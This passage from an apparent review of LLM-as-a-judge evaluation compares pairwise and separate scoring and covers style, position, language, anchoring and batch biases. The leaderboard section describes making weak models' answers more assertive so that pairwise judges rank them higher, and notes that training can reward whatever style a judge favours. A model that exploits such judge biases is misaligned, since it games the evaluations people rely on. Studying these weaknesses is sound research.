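Coarse scores may be insensitive to style only because they are insensitive to differences of every kind. A judge that often gives tied scores would have a low flip rate but would still be a poor judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, from 2026, gives some reason for this concern. A judge chose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Coarse separate scores tied in 67% of pairs, and choosing by score captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved over picking at random. In a test with two answers per prompt, switching from scores to explicit comparison raised this share from 21% to 61%.

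In another test with the formatting rules, Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge one answer that followed all three rules and one that broke one, two or all three. Without added style, both formats usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. Making the worse answer assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy if that answer broke one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of separate scores.

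This is the paper's best evidence that comparison distorts judgment. If comparison only made the judge more sensitive, a pairwise judge should still have detected a broken rule that was serious enough to affect separate scores. Instead, an assertive tone outweighed the broken rule, which suggests that tone had more weight in pairs. The test is less informative about subtle differences in quality, because a broken formatting rule is obvious once the judge checks for it.

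Separate scoring is safer against only some kinds of manipulation. Wang and colleagues note that text written specifically to fool a judge has been found to move separate scores more than comparisons.

### Could a developer use this to climb a leaderboard?

Tripathi and colleagues tested this on the six models in MT-Bench. They converted pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn each player's wins and losses into one number. They also converted separate scores into Elo ratings by counting the higher score as a win. They then used a GPT-3.5 model to make the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and had the judges assess them again.

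When Llama-3.3-70B compared answers in pairs, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the ranking, although the content of their answers was no better. The ranking changed less when the judge scored each answer separately.

However, the separate scores produced a strange ranking to begin with. Their bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, which put Alpaca-13B, a small early chat model, above GPT-4, clearly the strongest of the six. The pairwise ranking did not have GPT-4 in its bottom three. The separate scores were more robust on this test, but they seem to have been much worse at telling the models apart. They would have badly misled a developer choosing a model, even if nobody had tried to game them.

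### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

To measure accuracy directly, Jeong and colleagues gave five judges the first-turn questions from MT-Bench and the 319 pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the answer that disobeys the instruction tends to look better. On LLMBar, the judges' separate scores were weighted averages on a five-point scale, so ties were not a problem. The table shows the accuracy of separate scores minus pairwise accuracy.

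| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial, separate | LLMBar-Adversarial, pairs | Difference | Difference on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | +16.3 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | +12.8 | +12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | +10.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | +5.0 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | +1.9 | −17.1 |

Separate scoring did better than pairwise comparison on the misleading pairs for every judge, but pairwise comparison did better on MT-Bench for every judge except Llama. Separate scoring's advantage on the misleading pairs was smaller for more accurate judges, falling from 52 of the 319 pairs for GPT-3.5 to six for GPT-4o.

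Llama's pairwise accuracy on LLMBar is 48.6% in the main comparison but 61.4% in a breakdown by type of pair. The four categories in the breakdown do add up to 61.4%, so this isn't an arithmetic slip. The accuracy reported for separate scores is also exactly 61.4%, so someone may have copied the wrong row into one of the tables. If 61.4% is the correct pairwise figure, Llama is equally accurate in both formats.

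The lower figure seems more likely because Wang and colleagues found something similar with the same model. Using means and no explanations, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 58.8% of the difficult chat questions in RewardBench when it scored answers separately and 44.1% when it stated a preference. Without Llama, the differences still fall from 16 points to 10, then 5, then 2.

For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the gap between the two accuracies is 17.1 points in the results table but 15.1 in the chart. More importantly, the separate scores on MT-Bench were whole numbers, which often tie. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, using weighted averages instead of whole-number scores. Judging in pairs still did better for all four judges, by 12.3 points for GPT-3.5, 7.3 for GPT-4, 4.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Coarse scoring therefore doesn't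 fully explain why pairs do better on ordinary answers.

LLMBar's filter may also explain part of the gap on misleading pairs, because it favoured pairs that ChatGPT got wrong when comparing. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the test set partly consists of GPT-3.5's mistakes. Some of the decline from 16 points to 2 could be because GPT-4o makes different mistakes, not only because it is less easily distracted.

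Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a strong judge can compare misleading answers with little loss of accuracy, at least if it only has to say which is better. On the difficult chat questions, GPT-4o was less accurate when it scored both answers in one call than when it scored them separately. When it only stated a preference, it was right 79.4% of the time, almost the same as with separate scores. The three smaller judges were 4 to 15 points less accurate when stating a preference than when scoring separately.

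### Noticing a fault and discounting it

A judge might choose a polished but worse answer because it misses its fault, or because it notices the fault but gives it too little weight. To find out which, Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before giving its verdict. Two of them read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

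In one case, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its path. The other lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it preferred the list because it was broader and criticized the vacuum cleaner answer for lacking variety. When it assessed the list separately, as part of a method that combines separate analysis with a joint verdict, it criticized the list because the instruction had asked for a single example.

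This fits the idea that comparison changes how much weight a judge gives each quality. One example looks thin next to a long list, even though the user wanted just one.

The figure of 64 is weaker evidence than it may appear. The prompt asked for weaknesses in both answers, so the judge had to criticize the worse one and may have described its fault without considering it important. The accuracies Jeong and colleagues report alongside this check also match those of GPT-3.5, the weakest judge in their comparison. A stronger judge that notices a fault may be more likely to act on it.

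### What newer judges do

All the judges above date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. The closest recent comparison of the two formats is *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models that judge the quality of speech recordings, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the six could compare two clips.

When Huo and colleagues made a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five judges preferred the louder version, 54% to 62% of the time with ties counted as half. The effect was not consistent when the judges scored each version separately. One judge gave both versions identical scores but preferred the louder one when comparing them, and neither Gemini model's scores changed significantly.

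The judges also preferred richer wording to simpler wording with the same meaning, choosing it 71% of the time. Human listeners chose it 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Adding silence to the simpler clip or repeating its words did not make it win, so length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. When the judges scored each clip separately, they again showed no consistent preference.

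These results resemble those of Tripathi and colleagues, but sensitivity to small differences explains them at least as well as distortion does. When two clips differ only in loudness, even a tiny weight on loudness can decide the verdict. Human listeners also chose the louder clip 61% of the time. Larger changes affected separate scores too. When the same speaker read the same sentence in a neutral, happy, sad or angry voice, the emotion significantly affected the separate scores of four of the five judges that Huo and colleagues tested this way.

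Most of the recent evidence on text covers only one format. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs from MT-Bench and found almost no preference for longer answers. Its measure of this bias was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them, about a tenth the size of the effects reported in 2023. This suggests that length is much less of a problem than it was, but the result comes from one prompt and one way of varying length, so it may not hold for other tasks.

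Bias towards other aspects of style may have improved less. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a style bias between 0.10 and 0.76 before any correction, and warns that it could disadvantage models that use less formatting. Length preferences varied between model families, so a correction that works for one provider's judge may not work for another's.

Chance can also decide the winner when two answers are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers nearly the same average scores, with statistically insignificant gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The same judges still picked winners when they compared the answers, and often picked a different one when the comparison was repeated. When answers are equally good, a consistent winner suggests bias and a changing one suggests noise. A single verdict isn't enough to distinguish them,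 so there is reason to allow ties or repeat the comparison when answers are close.

### Answers in different languages

Like polish, language can make an answer more convincing without making it more correct. A judge may find a correct answer more convincing in English than in Swahili. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with seven judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect option, one in English and one in another language, and chose the better answer. The prompt told it to ignore the language.

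Zhou and colleagues measured language bias by comparing a judge's accuracy in two cases. In one, the correct answer is in English and the incorrect one is in another language, such as Swahili. In the other, the languages are swapped. A judge that ignores language should do equally well in both. When the questions were in English, most of the judges did better if the correct answer was also in English, so they favored English regardless of content. When the questions were in the other language, the results varied. Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model, still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, almost always favored the other language.

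Judges may favor English partly because they find it more predictable, but Zhou and colleagues found only a weak link between predictability and preference for M-Prometheus-14B. The correlations between how surprising an answer was and how strongly the judge favored it were about −0.3 to −0.4. The answer's language helped explain the verdicts further, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

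The experiment did not score answers separately, so it can't show that comparison causes or worsens the bias. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges scored answers separately and gave lower scores to those in languages with less training data. The title of *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the opposite shift. Either way, scoring answers separately does not remove the influence of language.

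Whether that influence matters depends on which answers are compared. If a judge adds half a point to every answer in Russian, the order of two Russian answers stays the same, but a Russian answer gains half a point on an English one. The results in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* fit this pattern. Separate scores varied considerably between languages, but they ranked the better of two same-language answers first about equally often in each language. For ordinary chat questions, Llama 3 did so in 87.6% of English pairs, 85.6% of Russian pairs and 85.4% of Italian pairs. These figures are somewhat inflated because they count ties as correct.

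### Do pairwise rankings still track ability?

If style often decides close comparisons, leaderboards built from them might reward style over ability. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks with known correct answers, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark in free text, and five AI judges, including OpenAI's o3, compared the answers without being given the solutions. Remeli and Hardt used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into a ranking, which they compared with the models' actual accuracy.

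The two rankings agreed closely. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for style or for judges' preference for their own answers made little difference.

Remeli and Hardt also had the judge mark each answer alone as correct or incorrect. When the judge was good at the task itself, this worked about as well as comparison. But with a weak judge on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, marking answers alone put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 20% for comparison. Comparison helped a weak judge here, unlike on LLMBar. A likely reason is that the wrong answers on SimpleQA were ordinary mistakes, which nobody had selected to look better than the right ones.

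In about 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. In those cases the judges relied on superficial cues, such as whether a model had got stuck repeating the same text, which lowered the chance of a judge preferring its answer from 0.81 to 0.29. When only one answer was correct, the effect disappeared. The formula at the start of this section predicts this for a judge with a modest style weight, because a large gap in quality outweighs the difference in style.

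A ranking based only on the comparisons that correctness could not decide still had a correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.80 for a ranking based on all comparisons (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Models that answer more questions correctly probably also tend to write better answers when they are wrong, so polish is a rough sign of ability unless someone adds it on purpose.

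Tripathi and colleagues made only the weakest models more assertive, and the pairwise ranking changed. A developer who trains a model to do well on a leaderboard could change the ranking in the same way, even unintentionally, because training will favour whatever style the judge rewards.

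## Scoring one answer while other answers or scores are in view

The experiments on style often changed both what the judge saw and what it had to return. A cleaner test keeps the answer and the rating scale the same and changes only what else is in the prompt.

### The same answer with and without its peers

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, ran this kind of test. They were interested in groups of AI agents that discuss a question, where a judge might read the discussion as well as the final answer. Their experiment has five steps:

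1. An agent answers a question in one to three sentences, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.
2. It reads six short responses under people's names. All six are correct, all six make the same false claim (that it causes arthritis, for example), or three are correct and three false.
3. It answers the question again.
4. A judge rates this final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, seeing only the question and the answer. This is the blind rating.
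5. The same judge rates the same answer with the six responses also in the prompt. This is the informed rating.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; and ARC-Challenge, which covers science. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters served as both agents and judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the TruthfulQA answers.

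The peers' responses clearly affected the agents' answers. On TruthfulQA, the average estimated probability that an answer supported the false claim was 14% when agents answered again without peers, 9% after six correct responses and 33% after six false ones. Because the answers themselves changed, comparing ratings between these groups would mix that change with the judge's own reaction to the peers, whereas rating the same answer twice would not.

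To measure the reaction, Guerra and colleagues fit a model in which each rating depends on an underlying score,

α(θ − β) + γd.

Here θ is the answer's quality, β is the judge's severity, and α is how strongly the judge responds to quality. The last term applies only to informed ratings. The variable d is +1 if all six peers are correct, −1 if all six are wrong, and 0 if they are split, so γ measures how much the judge's ratings move with the peers' correctness.

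Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of rating an answer 4 or 5 when blind. With Mistral-7B's γ of +0.637 on TruthfulQA, the chance rises to 65% next to six correct responses and falls to 35% next to six wrong ones. With Gemma-2-9B's γ of −0.327, it falls to 42% next to the correct responses and rises to 58% next to the wrong ones.

| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | γ on MMLU-Pro | γ on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
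| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

On TruthfulQA, only Qwen's value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The values for the two GPT models come from separate fits, so readers can compare their signs, but not their sizes, with those of the other models.

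### What the sign of γ shows

The sign of γ doesn't show whether a judge favors answers that agree with the peers, because the model doesn't include that agreement. Suppose all six peers are wrong. If γ is positive, the rating falls. The judge may have marked down a correct answer for disagreeing with the peers, but if the agent adopted their false claim, the lower rating is deserved. If γ is negative, the rating rises, and the judge could be rewarding a wrong answer for agreeing with the peers or a correct one for differing from them.

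Peers can also influence a judge whose γ is near zero. If every discussion made the judge stricter by the same amount, γ would stay near zero because the shift wouldn't depend on who was right.

Because the judges' reactions have opposite signs, adjusting all their informed ratings by the same amount wouldn't correct them. An adjustment that cancelled Mistral's reaction would make Gemma's worse. One adjustment per judge wouldn't be enough either, because Qwen barely reacts on TruthfulQA but reacts strongly on ARC-Challenge. Averaging over judges can hide the problem. The four open models' values average about +0.02 on TruthfulQA, which looks like no effect, but about +0.13 on ARC-Challenge.

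Guerra and colleagues suggest reporting each judge's results separately and comparing blind with informed ratings, for example by having the judge rate blind first. The peers in their study made only short claims, so the results may not carry over to debate transcripts, which also contain arguments.

### When a reference answer helps

Some added context, such as a reference answer, greatly improves judgment. Guerra and colleagues also had the four open judges rate the benchmarks' own correct and wrong answers to 1,500 questions on a five-point scale. Without a reference answer, the correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With the correct answer in the prompt as a reference, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30.

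Part of this gain arises because the correct answer was identical to the reference, so the judge could rate it highly just by matching the text. Real answers are rarely word-for-word copies of the reference.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem and uses stronger judges. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers to physics questions written by GPT-3.5. The average of the five models' marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when the models had no solution to refer to, and by 8.3% when they had the official one.

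With a deliberately false solution, the error rose to 31.6%. The judges often gave correct answers almost no marks because those answers didn't match the false solution. Some of this was due to the prompt, which told them to compare each answer strictly with the solution. They still ranked the answers fairly well. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking, down from 0.85 without any solution.

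Judges can also fail by ignoring a reference that they disagree with. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead, even when the prompt was designed to prevent this. A judge that ignores a false reference may also ignore a correct one when its own belief is wrong. A similar problem arises when the judge writes the reference itself. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), using the judge's own answer as the reference improved judgments on questions it had answered correctly and worsened them on the rest.

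Even a correct reference can mislead when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone, so that guessing gives 50%. On questions with a single right answer, a reference raised it from 64.5% to 91.9%. On news summaries, the results were very different:

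| What the judge saw with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 56.5% | 80% |
| A reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| The article | 76.9% | 31% |
| The article and a reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

A good summary can include facts that the reference summary leaves out. Kumar and colleagues think that the judge treated such facts as unsupported, even when it could confirm them in the article. In their tests, giving the judge the right source document lowered the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 7.5, while giving it an unrelated document raised the number to 20.9.

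Reference answers to factual questions can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that annotators judged correct but reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

Scored examples are another kind of reference, and they could give a judge the sense of range that helped people in Hsee's experiments. When Yeadon and colleagues added scored essays to the prompt, the models' average mark rose from 53.6 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3. Their ranking of the essays still had almost no relationship to the human ranking. But the human markers barely agreed with one another either, so examples might improve a ranking when the labels are better.

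### Earlier scores left in the prompt

When a judge scores a revised answer, the prompt may still contain the answer's earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores pull the new one toward them, an effect known as anchoring. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained no history, a note that the text was a revision, or a note with an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark, unrelated to the text's quality.

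The table compares the prompt that includes an earlier score with the prompt that includes no history. The three prompts together produced about 185,000 valid ratings.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
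| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically clear for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. It was largest for Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.71 standard deviations of that judge's scores.

The earlier score may not be the only cause, since the note also included an attempt number. On one story, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full note. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

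The full note lowered GPT-4.1's score for that summary by 0.43 points, and Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies. When they asked the judge to analyze each criterion separately before scoring, the drop grew to 0.63. When they warned it to disregard the note, the size of the earlier score no longer made a difference, but the drop was still 0.46.

A remedy that works on one task may fail on another. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to sort a company's messages into three categories. Seeing a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% on 219 messages. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the wrong label.

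Real earlier scores usually contain some information about quality, so a judge that takes them into account could be more accurate. But its score would no longer be independent of the earlier ones, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that they are right.

Earlier verdicts on other items can also affect a judge. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, asked after a conversation of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The history changed the probability of a verdict by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about. Temkit describes the effect as a pull toward the earlier verdicts. However, the reported average is negative, which by the paper's formula would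 mean a push away from them, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its size.

### Grading many answers in one prompt

Putting many answers in one prompt saves money because the judge reads the instructions only once. But the other answers and the judge's earlier verdicts can then influence each new verdict. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this effect by sorting the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. In one case, a model marked a student's biology answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third.

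Five models with four to nine billion parameters changed 11% to 22% of their decisions about harmful comments and short student answers when the items were regrouped into new batches. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. New batches changed 6% to 15% of the decisions made by four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, the five smaller models changed only 3% to 4%.

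These changes barely show up in overall accuracy. Suppose a judge gets 25% of items wrong whether it grades them alone or in batches, but only 18% of items are wrong both ways. Another 7% are wrong only when graded alone and 7% only when graded in batches, so 14% of decisions differ with no change in accuracy. This may not matter to someone who needs an average over many answers, but it probably would to a student whose mark depends on the batch.

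To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar edited the judge's output partway through a batch. Replacing its earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%. Hiding the earlier verdicts would therefore not remove all of the batch's influence. Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict still left more than half of the changes between batches.

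*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found similar changes when models decided which studies to include in a literature review. Moving from one study per prompt to batches of 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, batching raised Llama's overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, although it corrected only 29 decisions and made 85 worse. The score gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, so finding a few more outweighed many wrong inclusions.

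Scoring in batches can also bring scores closer to human ratings. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, had GPT-4 score ten texts per prompt, reshuffled the batches over five rounds and averaged each text's scores. On chat replies, the averages correlated at 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for a similar method that scored each text alone 20 times. Batches of mixed quality worked best, while batches of similar quality did slightly worse than scoring each text alone. This fits Hsee's account, since a mixed batch shows the judge what good and bad texts look like.

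A correlation over many texts can rise while individual verdicts still depend on the batch, so these results don't contradict those of Xie and Alanwar. When the majority verdict from 15 batches differed from the verdict on the item alone, the majority verdict agreed with the human label more often for some models and tasks.

### Keeping scores separate in practice

Scoring candidates separately requires a fresh context for each one, not just a new message in the same conversation. A separate call for each criterion may also help. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when a judge scored different qualities of an essay in one call, the scores influenced one another, and that separate calls halved this effect.

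The prompt should also leave out earlier scores, labels and attempt numbers. Telling the judge to ignore them is a poor substitute, because that worked unevenly for GPT-4.1.

The judge can still see reference material, provided it sees the same material for every candidate answer to a question. A fixed reference doesn't violate the independence condition, because it doesn't change when the other candidates do. If the judge had the reference for only some candidates, their scores couldn't be compared. In the check by Guerra and colleagues, correct answers scored almost a point higher on average with a reference than without one, which could easily reverse the order of two candidates.

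Separate calls need not cost much more than batches, since many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Suppose the instructions and reference are 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for), each answer is 300, and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring the judge's output and the cost of first storing the instructions, each separate call costs as much as 500 normal tokens. Without the discount it would cost 2,300, and an undiscounted batch of 25 would cost 380 per answer. To get the discount, the developer has to put all the shared text before the answer. Batches may still be good enough for easy judgments such as star ratings. Grading a small sample both ways would show how many decisions change.

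## Order, list length and the effect of a third candidate

When an AI judge sees several candidates together, their order can change its verdict. This effect is easiest to see and correct when there are only two candidates.

Suppose a judge prefers answer A 75% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when A comes second. The usual remedy is to judge both orders and average the results, which gives 60%. If coming first helps both answers equally, A gains 15 points in one order and loses 15 in the other, so averaging removes the effect of order.

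Many evaluators instead take one verdict from each order and declare a tie if the two disagree. If each verdict is drawn at random according to the judge's probabilities, this gives the same result on average. A wins in both orders 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 34% of the time, B wins in both 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 14% of the time, and the other 52% are ties, so A again gets 60% if a tie counts as half a win. But evaluators usually record only the judge's most likely verdict, which here is A in one order and B in the other, so the pair always ties. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging the probabilities first.

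Neither remedy helps if the judge has no preference between the answers themselves. If it always picks the first one, averaging gives 50% and the other rule gives a tie, even when one answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when the verdict on a pair flips, one order gives the right verdict and the other the wrong one. Judging both orders reveals such pairs but not which verdict is right. Averaging favors the answer with the stronger preference, but the judge may prefer it for a bad reason, such as a confident tone that sways it in both orders. Declaring a tie is more cautious, but it doesn't distinguish equally good answers from answers that the judge couldn't compare.

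Removing position bias may therefore do little for accuracy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight showed position bias, even though the prompts included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

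### How often do current judges flip?

Better judges generally flip less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) gave eight judges the LLMBar pairs in both orders and found a correlation of −0.96 between a judge's accuracy and its flip rate. Lukassen and colleagues also tested seven ordinary language models, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that from the flip rate. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges a harder task, choosing between very similar summaries of about the same length.

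| Judges | What they compared | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | LLMBar answers | 32% |
| Four MiniMax models, M2 to M2.7 | LLMBar answers | 12% to 15% |
| Two models from 2024 | Chat answers | 21% and 37%, beyond chance |
| Five models from 2026 | Chat answers | At most 6%, beyond chance |
| Four models, from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek-V3.1 | Similar summaries | 24% to 53% |

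The last row shows how much the rate depends on the pairs. Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they find little else to separate the candidates. The position their judges favored also depended on the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favored the second summary when the article came last, and overwhelmingly favored the first when the article came first. A correction worked out for one prompt may therefore make judgments worse with another. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion first reduced disagreement between its verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%.

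Some fairly recent models still have a strong order bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 favored whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored the second 68 times and the first 38 times. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed up to 24% of their verdicts beyond chance when the order changed. Two of them are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly reacted to order when it wrote an explanation before its verdict, so a model that is stable in one kind of output may not be stable in another.

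Not all published figures for position bias measure how often verdicts flip when the answers are swapped. *Reliability without Validity* reports how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%, which ranges from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen3-8B. A judge that favored the answer shown first in half its pairs and the answer shown second in the other half would score zero on this measure, even if every verdict flipped.

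### Place, label and wording

In most prompts, the first answer is also the one labelled A, so a preference for first place could be a preference for the letter. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the two by testing every combination of place and label for the same pair of texts. They measured the effect of place as the average probability a text gets in first place, over both labels, minus its average in second place, and did the same for the label. Their study covers three typed decision models and 702,000 judgments of jokes, helpful replies and summaries.

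| Model | Gain from first place (jokes / replies / summaries) | Gain from label B (jokes / replies / summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | −2.3 / −2.3 / −6.1 points | +3.9 / −1.6 / −0.5 points |
| Clef Flash | 0.0 / −0.1 / 0.0 points | −8.6 / −4.7 / +8.2 points |
| Perplexity Decider | +4.6 / −4.4 / −0.4 points | −1.5 / −0.4 / −1.4 points |

Clef Flash's verdicts depended on the letter labeling each answer, not on the answer's position. Lukassen and colleagues count it among the models with position bias, but they swapped the answers and left the labels in place, so their test may have picked up label bias instead. This swap is the right one for someone who only wants a fair verdict, because each text appears in both positions and under both labels. If the label moves with the text, the label bias remains.

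Judging a pair in both orders doesn't protect against the effects of other changes to the prompt. Agrawal and Mamidi added a note that 80% of readers preferred one text and 20% the other. Switching the two figures changed Perplexity Decider's choice on 40% of joke pairs, although it repeated almost every choice when given the same prompt again. Getting the same verdict twice is therefore weak evidence that a judge is robust. When the question changed from which reply was more helpful to which was less helpful, Clef Flash still chose the same reply in 68% of pairs.

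### The order of the score options

Separate scoring avoids position bias between candidates, but a judge that scores against a rubric still chooses from a list of scores and their descriptions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score each text ten times on a five-point rubric, with the scores listed in a different order each time. Each score appeared in each position twice, so a judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time.

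On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option more often, at 28% compared with 17% for the last, and GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. When the judge scored several criteria in one call, moving a criterion to a different place in the prompt changed that criterion's average score by up to 0.8 points.

The order of the scoring options doesn't break the independence condition, because every candidate faces the same options in the same order. It can still change a ranking if it affects some answers more than others. When Xu and colleagues replaced the scores from the standard order with averages over all ten orders, the top-scoring of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since whole-number scores tie much more often than averages.

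Telling the judge to ignore the order of the rubric's options barely reduced its bias. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders brought them closer to human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Shuffling the rubric a few times is better than repeating one order many times, because three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from ten, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8% of it.

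### Ranking a long list

Comparing every pair takes many more calls to the judge as the list grows. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares every pair of candidate translations in both orders and adds up the wins. With n candidates, this takes n(n − 1) calls, or 9,900 for 100 candidates.

Research on search engines has produced methods that use less compute. A fast retrieval system typically finds about 100 passages, and a language model then puts them in a better order. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best passage from a small set in each call, rather than from a pair, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from these picks.

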